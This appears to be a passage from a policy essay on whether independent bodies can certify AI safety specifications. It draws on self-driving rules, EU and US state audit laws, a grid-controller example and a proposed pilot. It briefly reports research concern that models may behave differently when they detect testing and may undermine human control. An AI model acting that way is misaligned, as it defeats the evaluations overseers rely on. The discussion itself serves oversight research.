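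In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which ministers must consider when they authorise a self-driving vehicle. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out a draft with ten principles. For example, vehicles should respond to hazards proactively, interact safely with vulnerable road users and operate only within the limits of their design. The overall standard is again a careful and competent human driver. The department considers this higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

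The department considered numerical targets, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It rejected them because collision rates vary between types of road, the results would arrive only after ministers had made their decision, and too few self-driving vehicles operate in Britain to provide the data. Great Britain has roughly one road death for every 200 million miles of driving, so a fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. The largest study the department cites, by the US operator Waymo on its own cars, covers 56.7 million miles. It found that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, which shows that outcomes less severe than death can provide evidence much sooner.

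Instead, the department chose to describe behaviour, on the view that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. This claim that the specification is adequate could be false, because an automated car could signal, brake and give way perfectly but make a rare error that no careful human would make. As a check, the Act requires ministers to report every year on how safe the vehicles have been in use.

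An examiner also needs a definition of behaviour before judging it. In workshops that the department commissioned, members of the public moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard but often found the phrase ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard for lane-keeping systems, based on a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. British officials have adapted the framework that examiners use in driving tests.

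The British standard is not yet in force. The department still has to analyse the replies to its consultation, and Parliament must approve the final statement, according to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026), a response from techUK, the technology industry's trade association. techUK supports the choice of behaviour over numerical targets but asks for further guidance on what the principles mean. In *Accelerating Physical AI Innovation and Adoption across the UK* (2026), it also asks the government to confirm the timetable for the full system of regulation as soon as possible.

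### Conditions for outside judgement

Driving is the clearest example of how much depends on limiting where a system is deployed. The same UN forum wrote a formula accurate to a hundredth of a second for motorways but asked for a safety case for roads in general. On a motorway, a committee can list the ways another vehicle may get in front of a car and calculate what a driver could do about each. In a city, a ball, a dog or a police officer's gesture may matter, and the examiner has to trust the manufacturer's list of situations or draw up a new one.

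Accident data did more to correct these specifications than examination before use did. The flaw in the safety assessment of MCAS got through Boeing's validation and the FAA's certification, and investigators exposed it after the crashes. They could do so because flight recorders preserved the sensor's readings and the pilots' actions, and because the investigators had no part in approving the aircraft. The UN's new rules require self-driving cars to carry data recorders for similar reasons. Investigators would have much less evidence about harms that leave no such record, such as a chatbot user's growing isolation.

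A shared reference specification makes criticism easier. Anybody could read the profile behind the Windows 2000 certificate, and one sceptical reader was enough to show that its assumptions did not fit the internet. Boeing's assessment of MCAS was confidential, so pilots and outside engineers could not question the four-second assumption until people had died. Even when a specification is public, readers must know the deployment to judge it, since the same profile can suit one buyer but not another.

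Organisational separation is not enough to make an examiner independent. The laboratories that evaluate protection profiles are separate companies, but checking whether the assumptions are true is not part of their job. The FAA had the authority to check the assumptions about MCAS, but it had delegated the review and lacked the information. An independent examiner needs permission to reject a specification's assumptions, access to the tests behind them, and enough expertise to propose a better test. It must also be able to survive the consequences of a refusal. A laboratory that refused to assume that Windows 2000's users were friendly would have risked losing Microsoft's business to a competitor that accepted the assumption.

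## Whether independent bodies can certify specifications for AI

A body that certified AI specifications would need the power to reject an assumption it did not believe, a power the evaluators of Windows 2000 lacked. New AI laws give outside assessors access to a developer's documents and some protection from its influence. But under most of these laws, assessors check only whether the developer followed the rules, many of which the developer wrote itself.

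### What assessors decide under current schemes

| Scheme | What the outside body decides | Who sets the limits on risk | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Whether the system meets the Act's requirements (most developers may assess themselves) | The developer, guided by European standards | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether the developer complied with the Act, including its own framework | The developer | Yes, from 2028 |
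| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Whether the developer has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law | State law and the developer | No, but auditors must register from 2029 |
| White House Accord | Whether the company's controls work as intended | The developer | No |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a check of adequacy. Developers of high-risk systems must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. A *conformity assessment* checks the system against these requirements before it goes on sale. Sometimes a *notified body*, an organisation approved by a national authority, carries out the assessment. It examines the developer's documents and can demand further tests, so it could reject a claim that the remaining risk is acceptable.

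Few developers will face an independent assessor under the EU's AI Act. Outside products that already have their own safety laws, most developers of high-risk systems assess themselves, including those whose AI helps keep an electricity supply safe. The main exception is biometric systems, but their developers can also assess themselves if they fully apply the EU's harmonised standards. Expert committees write these standards at the European Commission's request, and a system that meets them is legally presumed to satisfy the matching parts of the Act. An assessor therefore has little reason to ask whether a standard is good enough. Delays to the standards were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026. These now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as lifts.

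The EU's separate rules for general-purpose models do not involve a certificate. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, and those who sign the EU's code of practice set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The Commission's AI Office can test a model and demand changes, so it could in effect overrule those criteria.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, will require annual outside audits of companies with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. From 2028, each company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The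 legislature chose a size of accident, as the UK's Health and Safety Executive did with its criterion for 50 deaths, but did not say how rare such accidents must be.

The developer defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with this part of the Act, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. A developer could therefore pass by following a framework that tolerates far too much risk. Publication at least lets outsiders criticise the thresholds. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees such state laws as an emerging national standard for transparency.

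The June version of California's SB 813 would have had specially designated auditors verify that an AI system's level of risk was "appropriate in light of" its purpose, foreseeable misuse and the people it affects, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The text that the governor signed on 9 September, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), omits this wording and defines an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. California will still designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks, and one of these could offer an opinion on whether a specification is adequate. But no developer has to hire one, and the state does not endorse the systems they assess. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Senator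 Jerry McNerney, who wrote it.

According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a companion law allows only registered auditors to carry out these audits from 2029 and forbids them from having interests that would impair their independence. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the digest of the signed version mentions such a ban only during the audit.

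The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump signed it with Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Under the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an outside auditor assesses whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company decides what they are intended to do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document names no common auditor or test method.

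The signatories say it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. In October, the president also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. It will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### Proposals that go further

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, for discussion in June 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would require large developers to hire a licensed organisation twice a year to check compliance and also assess whether the developer's framework, policies and risk reduction were adequate. The draft would create a federal centre to write standards of practice for assessors. The value of these assessments would depend largely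 on whether those standards explained how to judge adequacy.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that governments set the outcomes they want and leave the methods to licensed private regulators. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better ways to achieve the outcomes. Government would monitor the regulators' results and could withdraw a licence. For an electricity grid, government might set a maximum number of blackouts per decade, and each regulator would decide which specifications would keep the grid within that limit.

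This makes adequacy measurable only for frequent harms. Suppose a private regulator supervises 100 chemical plants, each exactly at the British limit of one accident with 50 or more deaths in 5,000 years. It should see one such accident every 50 years on average. If poor specifications made the plants ten times as dangerous, it would see one every five years on average, and could easily go several years without any. If the government waited for accidents before withdrawing the regulator's licence, many people would already have died. Companies would also have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator, so the government would need to inspect the regulators' methods as well.

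Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The levels run from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks that should work even if a company tries to deceive the auditor. A higher level means readers can rely more on the auditor's findings. Like the Common Criteria's levels, it does not show whether the auditor compared the system with a good specification. A certificate of adequacy could use such a scale to show how thorough the assessment was.

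### Proofs that another organisation can accept

A regulator who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in question. Ammann lists this among the open problems of ARIA's programme. A partial solution is to use a *hash*, a short fingerprint of a file that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The developer gives the regulator the hash of the software in the proof, and secure hardware in each machine reports the hash of the software it is running, so the regulator can check that the two match.

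The developer may also want to keep its software secret. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be:

There is a program x and a proof c such that hash(x) = h and the proof checker accepts c as a proof that x meets ψ relative to m.

The regulator knows the hash h, the specification ψ and the world model m, but never sees x or c. Ammann thinks existing methods need further work before they suit systems of this size.

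This kind of secrecy works for verification but not for validation. If ψ were also secret, the regulator would learn that some program meets a specification it cannot read, and could not judge whether that specification was adequate. The world model also poses a practical problem. For example, a model of a national grid might reveal which substations to attack, so assessors with security clearance would have to examine it on everyone else's behalf.

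### A certificate for a grid controller

Ammann names grid balancing as a possible use for verified AI. Suppose a British operator wants an AI system to decide, second by second, how much power batteries and generators should supply. If a power station suddenly stops, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 Hz. The energy E stored in their spinning parts is proportional to the square of the frequency f, so a power shortfall P makes the frequency fall at a rate of

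P × f / (2E)

With a shortfall of 1.8 gigawatts and 200 gigajoules of stored energy, the frequency drops by 0.225 Hz per second. It falls below the lower legal limit of 49.5 Hz after about 2.2 seconds unless reserves respond. On a windy night with few conventional power stations running, the stored energy might be 120 gigajoules, which leaves 1.3 seconds.

A certificate of adequacy would have to state what the assessors assumed about such conditions:

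| Entry | What the grid controller's certificate might say |
|---|---|
| Intended deployment | Balancing Britain's grid with a listed set of batteries and generators, under a staffed control room |
| Hazards considered | Sudden loss of a power station or cable, faulty frequency sensors, delayed commands |
| Hazards excluded | Losses above 1.8 gigawatts, sabotage, and unsafe voltages, which other equipment should prevent |
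| Who chose the thresholds | Lawmakers for the frequency limits, the energy regulator for how often customers may lose power |
| Validation evidence | Replays of past disturbances, a trial in which the AI advised and humans acted, review by outside engineers |
| Conditions monitored | At least 200 gigajoules of stored energy, no possible single loss above 1.8 gigawatts, sensors that agree |
| When it lapses | After two years, after a change to the specification or equipment, or after harm in which the controller broke no rule |

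The specification could then require the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz while the monitored conditions hold. If any of those conditions fails, a simpler backup controller takes over. Ammann wants assessors to certify the main controller, monitor and backup as one system.

The assessors would not have to understand the neural network inside the controller. Ammann expects that the controller's proof may rest on a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns a number to every state of the grid: zero for perfect balance and a positive number for any other state. If every state with a number below 10 has a safe frequency, and the controller's actions always lower the number until the grid is balanced, then a grid that starts below 10 can never reach an unsafe frequency. Such a function is hard to find but much easier to check.

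Whether the specification is adequate depends on the other entries, and past blackouts show how an assessor might challenge them. On 9 August 2019, Britain's grid lost about 1.9 gigawatts after a lightning strike, including part of a wind farm and a gas power station. The operator held reserves for a loss of only about 1 gigawatt. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and automatic equipment cut off about 1.1 million customers. Most had power again within 45 minutes, but many rail passengers waited for hours because some trains had shut down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz and could not restart until a technician arrived. Someone from the railways could have listed that hazard, which grid engineers alone might have missed.

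An assessor should also challenge the exclusion of unsafe voltages, because a chain of excessive voltages caused a blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal in April 2025. The assessor should ask for evidence that other equipment will control the voltage, or refuse the certificate until the specification covers unsafe voltages.

Ammann suggests specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the AI system did nothing. A power grid would soon fail if nobody balanced it, so even a very poor controller could meet such a limit. The assessor should insist on a comparison with the methods operators use today.

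All these challenges concern measurable quantities, and many of these quantities have been recorded for a long time. Britain also has bodies with the authority to set thresholds, since the regulator Ofgem approves the operator's yearly assessment of frequency risk. An outside body could therefore give a well-founded opinion on this specification. But under the EU's AI Act, a company selling the same kind of controller in the EU could do the assessment itself.

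### A certificate for a general-purpose assistant

The same certificate does not work for a general-purpose public assistant, and the first problem is defining the intended deployment. Illinois requires developers to publish a model's intended uses, but an entry such as "answering questions" covers medical advice, legal disputes and conversations with lonely people. Assessors would need a list of hazards for each of these uses.

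They would also have to defend what they left out. The Illinois General Assembly excludes risks from information that the public can get elsewhere in a similar form. A certificate that applied this exclusion to everyday harms would not cover Dana's crash diet, because she could have found the same one on a website. No public body has decided how many users an assistant may harm in this way, so the developer would have to set the thresholds itself.

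Evidence is harder to collect too. If the limit were one seriously harmful conversation in 10 million, reviewers would have to read about 30 million randomly chosen conversations and find no serious harm to show with 95% confidence that the assistant meets it. At five minutes each, that is about 1,250 years of full-time work for one person. Some harm would also not be visible in the text.

Tests before release are cheaper, but a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a new edition of the Singapore Consensus, describe AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical challenge to safety testing. They want evaluations that still work when a model recognises them.

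Monitoring and expiry fail for similar reasons. A grid controller can measure frequency many times a second, but no instrument measures whether a user is becoming isolated from friends. And if the developer updates the model every month, a certificate that lapses with each important change may expire before the assessors finish.

A developer could instead ask for a narrower certificate. The developer might restrict the assistant to explaining the leaflets in medicine packets, for which pharmacists could list the dangerous errors, or seek a certificate for one kind of harm. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call for real-world trials of AI's effects on mental health, with a cautious, gradual release as in clinical trials. A good result would support a claim only about the people and months in the trial, not about the assistant's safety in general, and the certificate would have to state this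 limit prominently.

### Objections and replies

**Too few people can audit AI.** Business groups that opposed California's AB 1405 called the field of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked common standards and sufficient resources. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says the field has roughly a year and a half to build the expertise that the Illinois law requires. California's auditor registry may open a year after the Illinois audits begin.

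Supporters can answer that nobody will train as an assessor until there are customers. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, predicts that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit" (MLex, 2026). Demand should produce more auditors who can check whether a company followed its framework. People who can judge the framework itself will take longer to train, since they also need to know about grids, viruses or mental health. A certification body could start in fields that already have experts, such as electricity. California's law also requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from rival AI companies. These engineers are well placed to find faults, though their companies may share an interest in lenient standards.

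**The developer pays its own assessor.** Illinois and California forbid payment that depends on the result. But a developer in Illinois still chooses its auditor every year, so a strict auditor may lose the next year's contract. In June 2026, Anthropic, which would be one of the companies assessed, suggested a common fund and government funding as remedies.

There is good evidence that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting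 Firms* (2013) reports that these auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and that the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the source of payment mattered. It also relied on repeat measurements, and nobody can check a specification's adequacy by repeating a measurement. The closest equivalent is to give assessors some specifications with known faults and see whether they find the faults.

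**Frontier AI has no accident record** comparable to the decades of crash reports that aircraft assessors can learn from. The Illinois law will start one. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if somebody is in imminent danger, and the state will publish a yearly summary from 2029. The definition of an incident covers mainly deaths, injuries and loss of control, and the summary will be anonymous and combine many cases. Assessors may learn from it that something went wrong, but not which assumption was false. They need the detail that investigators had after the 737 MAX crashes. Lee and colleagues propose a registry of checked safety cases that oversight bodies could compare and trace over time. If each entry also listed later incidents, assessors could see which arguments had failed.

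AI systems change after certification. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but lets developers exempt some changes by describing them in advance. Its certificates last for at most four or five years, depending on the kind of system, which is a long time for an AI model.

The design with a monitor and a backup handles model updates better. If the proof relies only on those two parts, it stays valid when the operator replaces the AI model. The specification still needs to be reassessed, because a more capable model may find a harmful action that the specification permits and the old model never tried. For the grid controller, the operator could run each new model in a simulator first and send any unfamiliar strategy to the assessors. An assistant without a formal specification or a monitor lacks these safeguards, so each update could change any part of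 its behaviour.

### A pilot

Before requiring certificates, a government could test whether assessors can recognise an inadequate specification. It could start with 80 specifications for a grid controller, and the organisers would remove a necessary rule from, or insert a false assumption into, 40 of them. They would base these flaws on confidential reports of near misses so that the assessors could not look up the answers. Two certification bodies would examine each specification. The developer would choose and pay one, which would have future contracts at stake, while the organisers would assign the other at random and pay it from a common fund.

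The organisers would count how many faulty specifications each group caught, how many sound ones it rejected and how often the two bodies agreed. With forty faulty specifications, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a large effect of payment, such as a fall in the share caught from 80% to 50%. If each examination took 200 hours, the 160 examinations would take about 16 person-years. A government could afford this, but the work would occupy a large share of the assessors now available.

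Controllers that met the approved specifications would then run alongside the real control room for a year, giving advice that nobody had to follow. Independent engineers would look for advice that met the specification but would have caused harm if followed. This stage matters because the planted faults cover only known hazards.

The organisers should fix the pass mark in advance, for example by requiring assessors to catch at least 36 of the 40 faults and reject no more than 8 of the 40 sound specifications. Catching 36 of 40 would still be consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 76% to 97%. The organisers should then repeat the exercise with an assistant limited to medicine leaflets, and finally with an unrestricted one. If assessors passed on the grid controller but failed on the unrestricted assistant, a government could require certificates for grid controllers and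 refuse to recognise them for general-purpose assistants.
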